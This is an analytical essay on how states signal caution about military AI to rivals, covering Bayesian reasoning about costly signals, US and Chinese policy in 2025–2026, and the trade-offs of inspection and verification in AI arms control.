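A foreign government seldom sees another state's test results or watches its officers check a target. It has to judge how careful that state is from visible evidence such as published rules, budgets, laws, audits and conduct in war. This evidence should reassure the government only if a careless state would be less likely to produce it than a careful one. Many careless states would publish a testing policy, so the policy alone is weak evidence of care.

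### How much a signal should change a rival's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how weak. Suppose a rival thinks a state is equally likely to be cautious or reckless with military AI. It expects 90 per cent of cautious states to publish a testing policy, but also 80 per cent of reckless ones. Once the state publishes a policy, the rival should put the probability that it is cautious at:

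(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

Suppose the state instead funds an independent test office that can stop a weapon. The rival expects 90 per cent of cautious states to accept such an office, but only 20 per cent of reckless ones. The probability is then:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

The test office is more persuasive because most reckless states would be unwilling to set one up. Expense alone doesn't help a rival tell careful states from reckless ones. If both kinds would willingly pay for a billion-dollar programme, a rival that sees one will still put the probability that the state is careful at 0.5.

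Not publishing a policy can change a rival's estimate of a state more than publishing one does. In the first example, 10 per cent of cautious states and 20 per cent of reckless ones publish no policy, so the absence of one lowers the probability that a state is cautious from 0.5 to 0.33. A government may therefore reassure its rivals only slightly by having a testing policy, yet alarm them by scrapping it.

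A suspicious rival is much harder to persuade. If it starts out only 10 per cent confident that the state is cautious, the test office raises this to 33 per cent. The rival must also be able to tell a real office from one that exists only for show. If another 50 per cent of reckless states would set up an office that looks the same from abroad but never stops anything, a rival that starts out 50 per cent confident would rise to only 56 per cent. A public record of weapons the office had delayed would help a lot, which is one reason the Pentagon's silence about its reviews of autonomous weapons matters.

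Safeguards can also show that a state is careful without showing that it is peaceful. An aggressor wants weapons that work, so a well-funded test range may show only that a state will have few accidents. A strict limit on when weapons may fire is better evidence of peaceful intentions, because an aggressor gives up more by accepting it. But a peaceful state gives up something too, since it might have wanted the same freedom in its own defence. In this respect, reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one, because a government that really means to fight may give up nothing by making a threat that works.

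### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, applies the idea of costly signals to AI. It defines these signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it breaks its word, and it describes four ways such a loss can arise.

A government ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that it would be embarrassed to break, such as a promise to test its AI models. It incurs sunk costs when it pays at the start, for example by building test facilities. Instalment costs fall due later, for example for continuing verification of AI systems. Reducible costs come at the start, but the government can recover some of the money through its later behaviour. CSET's examples include investment in AI models that are easier to interpret, which might be expensive to develop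 but save money later on testing and accident investigations.

CSET's general definition of a costly signal, in which the sender suffers a loss if it breaks its word, best fits signals that tie a government's hands. It fits a test range less well, because the government has spent the money whether or not it keeps its word. A rival can infer from the range only how much the government was willing to spend.

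Applied to four common safeguards, the scheme gives roughly this picture:

| Safeguard | Kind of cost | What a rival can see | Burden on a reckless state | How easily the state can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published directive | Tied hands | The text, but seldom how officials apply it | Light, especially if the wording is vague | A senior official can replace it |
| Funded test office | Sunk costs for ranges, instalments for staff | Budgets and staff numbers, but few results | Moderate | A minister can cut the staff quickly, but the ranges remain |
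| Limit set by statute | Tied hands | The law, but not secret waivers | Heavy if the limit is clear | The legislature has to change the law |
| Outside audit | Instalments, partly reducible | Published findings | Heavy if the auditor can publish bad news | Officials can obstruct it without changing any law |

Directive 3000.09 is the easiest safeguard for a rival to see and for the United States to reverse. The Department of Defense published it online, but a deputy secretary approved it, and her successors can replace it. It also leaves out software that only advises commanders, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Chinese officials could therefore trust the directive completely and still learn little from it about the software that generated target coordinates in Iran.

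A statute is harder to reverse than a directive. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that a section of the defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. For other weapons, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) urges Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement by law. Such a law would be a stronger signal than the directive if its wording were clear enough for an outsider to recognise a breach.

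An outside audit is persuasive mainly because the government does not control what the auditor finds. Good records are expensive to set up, but armed forces that use the findings to fix faults can recover some of the cost. Reckless armed forces would pay for the records and also have to explain what was in them. GAO's October 2026 report embarrassed the Pentagon, which gives Chinese analysts more reason to trust it.

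### When an aggressor would pay any price

Costly signals work less well if a rival fears losing everything. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether the United States could reassure its adversaries if it were about to gain AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. An adversary facing that threat might attack first. Both a restrained and an aggressive United States would want to avoid such an attack, and the aggressive one would gain more from being left alone.

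Suppose that reassuring a rival is worth 2 units to a restrained state and 5 to an aggressive one, which intends to use its advantage later. The restrained state will spend up to 2 on a signal, but the aggressive state will spend that much too, so the rival cannot tell them apart by their spending on test ranges or their promises to spend more later. A limit on weapons might distinguish them if the restrained state lost 1 by accepting it, because it rarely wants to do what the limit forbids, and the aggressive state lost 6. The limit would have to remain in force even after the state became powerful enough to ignore it.

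Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary promises would survive such a shift in power. Voters might not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. They consider reducible costs more promising. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment, though this has little precedent. They also discuss making aggression impossible, such as by building AI that reliably refuses to help with it. Developers cannot yet build such AI, and an adversary would struggle to confirm that there was no other, hidden system.

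This is an extreme case, as they acknowledge. An adversary that doubts AI can bring such an advantage, or doubts that the advantage would last, would need less reassurance. Most military AI today is nowhere near that powerful. An ordinary test office can reassure a rival worried about faulty drones more than it can reassure a rival that expects to lose its independence.

### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

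Even a convincing signal is evidence only about the government that sends it. Patell and Guest note that standard models of costly signals assume that a state's intentions stay the same, although leaders change their minds and leave office. Suppose a rival is 82 per cent sure that the present government is cautious but sees a 40 per cent chance that new leaders will be in charge when a weapon enters service. If it knows nothing about those leaders and gives them even odds of being cautious, its confidence that whoever is in charge then will be cautious is 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 69 per cent.

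American policy has recently given rivals good reason to discount US safeguards in this way. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI models. The Pentagon halved its operational test office that May, and in 2026 Hegseth called for AI adoption at "wartime speed". *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum that took a more cautious approach than before. Faster adoption of advanced AI was also a stated aim of both documents.

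The cuts to the test office are probably the most informative of these changes, because they undid a safeguard that costs money every year. Suppose a rival thinks that 20 per cent of cautious governments would halve such an office, perhaps to remove duplication, and that 60 per cent of reckless ones would. If the rival was 82 per cent confident before the cuts that the government was cautious, it should now be 60 per cent confident. These figures are invented, but a rival could ignore the cuts only if it thought a cautious government was nearly as likely to make them as a reckless one.

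A foreign government can infer less from the June order than it might seem. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that, under one clause, nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval before a company develops or releases a model. CSET gives licensing as an example of a sunk cost, so the order lacks one signal that a foreign government might have found convincing. The order concerns AI models in general rather than weapons, but the armed forces increasingly use the same models.

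Congress has been steadier, adding to the Pentagon's reporting duties in three successive defence acts. These duties are harder to reverse than a memo, but the reports go mostly to committees in Washington, so Chinese officials will see little of them.

A foreign government may also mistake delay for restraint. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks that keep the Pentagon from changing as quickly as it wants. If American drones arrive late, a Chinese analyst cannot easily tell whether testers held them back or the Pentagon failed to buy them in time. If the cause was bureaucratic, the apparent restraint will disappear once the bureaucracy improves.

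### Chinese readings of American rules

Chinese officials have reacted sharply to the removal of limits. On 11 March 2026, Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, was asked about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. According to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, he said that letting algorithms decide life and death would weaken ethical restraints and accountability in war. He also opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance". Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026) reports his most widely headlined remark, that the dystopia in *The Terminator* could come true. *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, put more emphasis on keeping all AI weapons under human control.

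Jiang's complaint implies that limits on military AI are worth having. But he did not credit the United States with the limits it still had, such as Directive 3000.09, and careful testing would do nothing to relieve his concern about dominance. His statement was also weak evidence of sincerity, because a government that hoped to slow American forces down while speeding up its own could have said the same.

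Eight days earlier, China's foreign ministry had responded to reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools to search for weaknesses in Chinese power grids and other networks. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), includes a quotation from someone familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, who called the plan a response to "what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails". The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace. Each side cited the other's lack of restraint, and the American source used it to justify new tools.

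China does not object to military AI as such. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that the military use of AI had become an irreversible trend and that responsible use mattered for everyone's security, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). An American official could make the same criticism of this statement that Jiang Bin made of American policy, since Shen endorsed responsible use without revealing how China's forces test their AI.

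Chinese scholars have made more specific criticisms. Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued in an interview with the state newspaper China Daily that language models were not predictable, stable or safe enough for lethal autonomous weapons. Yang (2026) reports in *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理* that he also thought the American push to build AI into its forces could stimulate a global arms race, and wanted the major powers to agree on red lines. His doubts about language models are close to the reservations Anthropic and some American officers have expressed. *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Fudan analysis of the limits on American military AI, begins with agreements that the Pentagon announced on 1 May with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put advanced AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use".

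Chinese analysts may treat American companies and the American state as one actor. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked American state power to the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go program AlphaGo. If analysts in Beijing still think this way, they may have seen Anthropic's bans on certain military uses as an American limit, and the company's punishment as the government's decision to remove that limit.

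These reactions give little sign that Chinese officials or scholars regard American rules as restraint, and they do not show that Beijing reads Directive 3000.09 as permission to build autonomous weapons. That reading is easier to find among Americans. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that experts found no major new limits in the 2023 version, but a helpful flowchart for getting a weapon approved. Klare's *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (2023) said the directive seemed intended to speed up deployment. Kahn's *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) was more favourable, describing an update that offered clarity and transparent governance without substantial changes.

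The three articles disagree less than they appear to. Officials can use a flowchart to see which checks a weapon must pass, and the weapon's developers can use the same flowchart to work out how to get it approved. A Chinese analyst can read all three articles and choose the interpretation that fits what he already believes.

Some people think the directive is much stricter than it is. In 2021 an American colonel who worked on defences against drones said that Pentagon policy required a person to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected him. Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders still cite a requirement that does not exist. The mistake may reassure a rival for a while, but if the rival discovers the real wording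 during a crisis, it could conclude that the Americans had misled it.

Misunderstandings are also likely between languages. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security. Participants found they needed parallel glossaries to understand each other's terms, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. A promise of "human control" will not reassure a government that uses the phrase to mean something stricter.

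### Chinese doubts about Chinese systems

American analysts face the same problem when they study China, and they have less to read. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have not published detailed official guidance on how they mean to use AI in war, but Chinese specialists write about it in journals meant for one another. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 of their articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Officers and researchers from the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry another 16.

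The scholars Bresnick cites wanted China to build military AI systems and hoped AI would let the PLA overtake American forces, but they also worried about the technology. Many doubted that people could explain or control what AI systems do. Several feared that unreliable weapons could kill civilians or friendly troops, or start a war between great powers. Most thought that new technologies could damage strategic stability, partly by encouraging pre-emptive strikes and arms races.

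Their complaints about testing would be familiar to American testers. They wrote that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter, that trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that the PLA lacked agreed standards for evaluating intelligent weapons. Some wanted developers to test each drone, sensor and network alone and then as part of a larger system, because a drone that works alone may fail in a swarm.

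Other problems were more specific to China. The PLA has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training or testing AI. Its exercises are less intense than real fighting. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy said that some military data was still on paper and that staff seldom digitised it.

These articles are better evidence than a diplomatic speech, because their authors were addressing other Chinese specialists and had little reason to tailor their message to foreigners. They show that people close to the PLA understand the dangers, but not that its commanders act on this understanding, and Bresnick makes no claim about the authors' influence. Censorship may have removed some criticisms. Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, since openly criticising the PLA can harm a career. This is sensible, but it may overstate the authors'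 doubts, because people also recommend improvements to things that already work well. The newest articles date from 2022.

The Chinese experts also thought the United States was ahead. Bresnick said on a podcast from the law and security website Lawfare that Americans worry about China catching up, while the Chinese worry that the gap may be widening. This makes safeguards harder to interpret correctly, because a state that thinks it is falling behind may take its rival's careful testing as preparation for an even larger lead.

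### Party control and the fear of delegating

Two views of closed political systems lead to opposite expectations about China. The first is that such a system faces fewer constraints in an arms race. No independent legislature, auditor or newspaper can stop a Chinese programme, and a company could hardly refuse the PLA as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* describes how the PLA also draws on civilian universities and private firms for its AI. Cole McFaul, a CSET analyst, called the ambition in the data he studied surprising and noted the wide range of technologies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China’s PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* reports that the PLA wants to be first, or close behind, in using generative AI on the battlefield, but faces political and economic obstacles.

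On the second view, the leaders of closed systems are reluctant to let machines decide anything important. AI Frontiers' commentary gives the example of China's Chairman Responsibility System, under which only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA, has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The chairman is Xi Jinping, who also leads the Communist Party. A leader who has gathered so much power in one office is unlikely to delegate it to a computer.

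According to the commentary, a study of more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests for proposals found none for using AI in nuclear decisions. This is consistent with the second view, but the PLA would probably not advertise such a project.

Both views can be right, because a state can buy AI without delegating decisions to it. A leader who wants to direct a war from Beijing has good reason to quickly buy software that gathers information and passes on orders, but may refuse to let a drone commander in the South China Sea, let alone the drone itself, decide when to fire. Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit how much it gains from AI that advises commanders, presumably because officers who must wait for orders cannot act on the advice in time.

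The fear of delegating may weaken when communications fail, which is when it matters most. Some Chinese authors in Bresnick's earlier study wanted more autonomous weapons because an enemy can jam radio links and underwater drones can barely communicate. A drone that has lost contact with Beijing can stop, return home or act on its own, but central control can't guarantee any of these responses unless someone has programmed and tested that response beforehand.

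Party control differs from technical oversight. Political officers share authority with commanders throughout the PLA, and their main task is to keep the force loyal to the party. A loyal unit can still field a drone that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship. Officers may also hide bad test results from superiors who expect success, although the American Mark 14 torpedo case shows that open societies have this problem too.

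A leader's wish to keep control is credible without any costly signal, because keeping control serves the leader's own interests. American officials can reasonably expect Xi to resist giving AI control of nuclear weapons, whatever his government says about responsible AI. But they can infer little from this about his intentions towards Taiwan, since an aggressive leader would want to keep control as much as a peaceful one.

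The evidence on Russia is thinner. President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". AI Frontiers compares this remark with the claim in the current American National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future". Such statements can undo much of the reassurance a government hopes to provide by publishing a policy on safe testing.

### When only one side has safeguards

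China publishes little about testing, but this is weak evidence that it is reckless, because a closed state keeps nearly every programme secret, whether it is careful or not. Suppose 95 per cent of cautious closed states and 98 per cent of reckless ones would publish nothing. Silence would then lower the probability that a state is cautious from 0.5 to only 0.49. An American official might still think China reckless because of its silence, as the source who mentioned a "lack of guardrails" seems to have done. The United States has always published more, so if it stopped, its rivals could reasonably be much more alarmed.

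The more open state also exposes more of its failures. A Chinese official can read GAO's account of unfilled responsible-AI posts, while an American official has no equivalent report on the PLA. A naive comparison would make the American programme look worse simply because it was open to inspection. CSET warns that when the United States promotes AI that respects democratic values, it exposes itself to charges of hypocrisy. Rivals can support those charges with evidence from American auditors and journalists.

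A one-sided safeguard is more likely to last if it benefits the state that adopts it. Better tests of reliability help the state that runs them even if its rival tests nothing, so a government can keep them up alone. For the same reason, a rival can infer little from them about that government's intentions. A firm ban on some kind of attack would be better evidence of intentions, but it is hard to sustain if the rival does not match it, because generals and legislators will ask why their forces should accept a disadvantage. Americans for Responsible Innovation tries to avoid this difficulty by defending a legal minimum of human involvement as a way to manage risks to American operations. If that case is sound, Congress could adopt the minimum without waiting for China, though Chinese officials might then see it as a way to make American forces more effective.

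A signal's meaning can also change as others learn to copy it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which is mainly about companies, says that a signal's value depends partly on how easily it can be faked, its context, and how incentives change its meaning over time. When the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, few armed forces had any. Most major powers now endorse responsible military AI in some form, so another set of principles would reveal much less about the state that issued it.

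A state's conduct is harder to copy than its written policy. Patell and Guest cite evidence that a reputation for restraint makes later reassurances more credible. A state can build that reputation without an agreement, by keeping to its own limits when breaking them would be useful, and rivals can see in wartime whether it does. By March 2026, according to TRT World, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times was reporting that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Analysts in Beijing will probably learn more about American restraint from the investigation of the school at Minab, if the Pentagon releases it, than from the next version of Directive 3000.09.

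## Why rivals keep military AI secret, and when openness does harm

A government could settle many of its rival's doubts by letting foreign inspectors examine its weapons. Governments seldom agree to this, even when they have kept their promises, because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also see how to attack the base. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is the main obstacle to agreements that limit weapons. Military AI makes the problem worse because inspectors would have to examine software.

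### How much inspection is enough

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it and offers it a reward for restraint. A secret programme costs k in each period and has a probability λ of succeeding. Success is worth G to the state that cheats, compared with its payoff if the deal collapses. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and it is the most that the watching state can offer as a reward. Monitoring detects an unfinished programme with probability τ. Leaving out the model's discount for later payoffs, cheating does not pay if:

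[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left-hand side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, since a finished weapon becomes obvious and monitoring may expose an unfinished one. The right-hand side is the expected gain from the programme minus its cost.

Suppose S is 4, G is 10 and k is 0.5. If the programme has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, monitoring has to detect the programme at least 22 per cent of the time. If the chance of success is 40 per cent, because the weapon is quicker to build, that minimum rises to 79 per cent.

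There is also a limit to how much monitoring a state can safely allow. The more inspectors learn, the more their state would gain by attacking or building up its own forces while its rival was still open to inspection. Past some point, it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. The other state can foresee this and will refuse such close inspection. If that point comes at 60 per cent in the example, the two states can agree to limit the slower weapon but not the quicker one.

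If inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, the states in this model would always reach a deal, however much they distrusted each other. With good enough monitoring, a state would discover any cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed.

Iraq before the 2003 war is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which senior American officials took as a sign of guilt. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would therefore have shown plotters how to reach him. He had reason to fear this because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

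States also hide weakness from their allies. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France had found out, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The great powers did limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count without inspections.

In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them itself. The treaty of 1987 relied on narrower checks. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. However, Mikhail Gorbachev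 came to power between the two rounds of talks and changed much else in Soviet policy, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the narrower checks.

A closed state gives up more secrets to inspectors than an open one does, because a free press will already have published some of what inspectors would learn. If China refused to let foreigners inspect its military AI, American officials who took the refusal as proof of recklessness might repeat their mistake over Iraq.

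### What inspectors would learn from a targeting model

Suppose two states agree that software like the rocket-launcher program may mark targets for an analyst but may never send them straight to a weapon. One state could offer its rival four kinds of evidence that it is complying.

| Evidence | What it shows about the agreement | How a rival could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | That testers measured errors, but not who approves strikes | Recreate the conditions in which the program fails |
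| Training data | What the program should recognise | Work out what the state's sensors can see, and where they have looked |
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | How the program responds to any image, but not who approves strikes | Try out camouflage on a copy until something works |
| Operating limits | When the program must stop or wait for a person | Stay outside the limits, or trigger them by jamming a radio link |

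Detailed test results can show a rival how to avoid detection. Suppose a program that searches images for launchers finds 95 per cent of those in the open but only 40 per cent of those under a certain kind of netting, and a tenth of the test images show the netting. The average is about 90 per cent. A rival that knows only the average will expect about 10 in every 100 of its launchers to escape detection. If it sees the detailed results, it can buy the netting and expect about 60 to escape.

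The model's weights are the most dangerous evidence to share, and they would show almost nothing about whether a state is keeping an agreement to require human approval. That depends on the software and wiring that connect the model to weapons, which inspectors could examine separately. Such an inspection would reveal much less sensitive information, but a rival would still have to trust that the units it hadn't inspected were connected the same way.

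Strong and weak states both benefit from secrecy. A ministry may hide how badly its program works so that its rival overestimates it, or hide how well it works to avoid prompting countermeasures.

### Technology with many uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked which technologies make this trade-off most severe. They studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, counting some more than once because they changed so much over time, for a total of 29 cases. They classified each case by how easily an observer can tell the technology's military versions from its civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

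| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military versions easy to recognise | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Technology creates few obstacles to a deal | 16 cases, including warships. Inspectors might see too much, but states can often check from a distance |
| Military versions hard to recognise | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States need close inspection and can often tolerate it | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and modern drones. States need close inspection and cannot tolerate it |

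Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone". States have reached hardly any agreements there, and the main exception, the ban on biological weapons, has serious verification problems. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so only inspectors could have told the difference. But by then satellites supported so many military and commercial activities that the Reagan administration thought inspections might create "an unacceptable risk".

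Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the dead zone too, and they describe the obstacles to controlling it as insurmountable. But AI was not one of their cases. They left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, and their description of AI as an "enabling technology" suggests that it would not have qualified. They also treat AI as one technology, although inspecting a torpedo's guidance program is very different from inspecting a data centre that trains chatbots.

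A technology can also leave the dead zone or come close to doing so. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and civilian space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Later the military moved its missiles into silos, which looked nothing like a space centre, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in talks on long-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit the resulting agreement more to better spy satellites. In either case, the two sides could agree because checking had become easier, whether or not they trusted each other more.

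Software makes military uses harder to recognise and easier to change. Lamberth and Scharre explain in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a state can update a weapon's software after the inspectors leave. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such rapid changes raise λ, the chance that cheating succeeds, so monitoring has to be much closer.

A military may use the same commercial model to summarise intelligence, plan deliveries and help choose targets. An inspector who examines the model to check one of these uses may learn how to disrupt the others. The supplier would also worry about its trade secrets.

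Lamberth and Scharre agree that states could not enforce a ban on all military AI, but they think narrower limits may be possible. A century ago governments regulated poison gas and submarines, with mixed results, without trying to ban chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Such limits were most likely to succeed on weapons that armies did not value much. That is discouraging for AI, because many governments expect it to transform war.

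### When openness makes a crisis worse

Openness can do harm even when it exposes no military weakness. In a 1999 article, the political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord examined seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the 1969 border dispute between China and the Soviet Union. The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information* reports that neither side wanted war in any of them, but four ended in war. Open societies produce many statements, and foreigners struggle to tell which ones reflect government policy. A government that already expects hostility tends to notice the threats and overlook the rest.

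One of their examples of this noise is the 1967 crisis between Egypt and Israel. Israeli politicians were arguing over whether to fight or keep negotiating, so an Egyptian official could find an Israeli statement to support almost any view of Israel's intentions.

Jost (2025) argues in *Lost in Transmission* that when leaders and bureaucrats divide the work of government, bureaucrats sometimes send foreign countries messages the leader did not intend. The United States already sends mixed messages about military AI, since Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment and Hegseth's January memo calls for speed.

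More information does not always calm suspicion. The United States published a great deal about its Space Shuttle, yet Soviet officials feared it could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. Some Soviet analysts thought the published costs made so little commercial sense that the Shuttle must have a hidden military purpose.

Lord later wrote a book on the subject. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Limits of Transparency*, she warns that information about military capabilities may reveal a weakness and encourage the strong to attack the weak. She also points out that some disputes are real conflicts of interest, which disclosure will not resolve.

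Seven crises are too few to show that openness usually makes matters worse, and nobody can test how they would have gone with less information. Much of the noise in such crises comes from political argument, and a published testing protocol should produce less noise than a quarrel in parliament. Lord herself thinks transparency is good for international politics on balance and may prevent some conflicts.

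Too little information is also dangerous, because governments tend to assume the worst about what they don't know. When American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, they relied almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them. Better information might have prevented the resulting war.

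West Germany reached the opposite decision in the 1960s. Its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would let the Soviet government confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack. West Germany accepted the risk of espionage because the inspectors would learn about its nuclear plants but little about its military forces.

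The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits several treaties between Russia and the West with making the security environment more predictable. It does not test this claim, and the governments may already have been on better terms when they signed.

These cases suggest that disclosure helps most when it addresses a specific fear and reveals little else, as West Germany's inspections did. A general release of documents about military AI might reveal much more without addressing any specific fear.

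### Checks that expose less

Several methods could confirm one fact about a military AI system while keeping most other details about it secret. Some are much closer to ready for use than others.

| Method | What it could confirm | What it leaves open | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a review process | Officials must test and approve weapons | Whether they do it well | In use, since several states publish their policies |
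| Limits on size, range or payload | A state has given up a whole class of weapon | What software its other weapons run | Well established in missile treaties |
| Firing hardware that needs a person | A weapon cannot fire until an operator acts | Whether other units have the same hardware | Simple engineering, but untried as a treaty check on AI |
| Tamper-evident logs | Nobody has altered a record | Whether the record was true and complete | Common in civilian computing, unproven in arms control |
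| Tracking AI chips and data centres | A state's capacity to train large models | What it uses them for | Partly in use through export controls |
| Mathematical proofs about hidden software | A program has a certain property | Whether the weapon runs that program | Research, mostly on small models |

The verification methods that are ready now mostly avoid inspecting software. For instance, a treaty could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. Lamberth and Scharre note that Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missiles because nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. A major drawback is that armed forces would also lose drones that worried nobody.

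Hardware is a more precise option. A launcher's firing circuit could have a gap that only an operator can close, and inspectors could check the circuit without seeing the targeting model. Lamberth and Scharre also suggest storing approved code in memory that nobody can rewrite. But engineers could fix a fault in that code only by replacing the part, which would be a serious drawback in a war where the enemy adapts every few months.

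In a tamper-evident log, each record has a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the record. Each new record includes the previous record's fingerprint, so altering an old record would change every later fingerprint. A state could give its rival the latest fingerprint each week and keep the records secret. If one of its drones sank a ship by mistake, it could open the relevant records and show that nobody had rewritten them since the accident.

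Such logs would also allow spot checks. Suppose a state has 1,000 sealed records of attacks and its rival picks 20 at random to open. If 10 per cent of the attacks lacked human approval, the rival has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If only 1 per cent lacked it, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Spot checks would therefore probably expose frequent violations but miss rare ones. They also fail if the armed forces keep some attacks out of the log or record approvals that nobody gave.

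Lamberth and Scharre discuss devices that would alert inspectors whenever a weapon's software changed, but these would need further technical advances. In a crisis, such an alert might also lead a rival to mistake a routine update for preparations to break the agreement.

Chips are easier to track than software because they are physical objects, and training the largest models takes thousands of them. Using a finished model takes far fewer, so limits on chips would do little to restrict a targeting program that already exists. The limits would also need frequent revision, because models come to need less computing over time. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing needed to reach a given standard of image recognition halved every nine months. At that rate, a limit set just below what a capability requires would be about 16 times too high after three years.

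A neutral monitor could in principle see everything and report only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could remove the trade-off, but only if both sides believe the monitor is impartial and spies cannot infiltrate it. The CIA's use of inspections in Iraq makes that harder to believe.

### The argument over AI arms control

In September 2025 the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of valuable tasks.

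Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer because states would have clearer expectations of one another. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on a faster race also being more open, but a government in a hurry has more to hide from its rivals. Openness can also add danger, since in some models of races, rivals take more risks when they know they are nearly level.

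Another contributor, James Fearon, doubts that AGI would let a state disarm a nuclear rival in a first strike. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so a false fear of such a strike could still start a war. He includes transparency as one way to reassure leaders. Transparency would be hard to use here, because inspecting a few sites could not prove that a state had no such capability anywhere.

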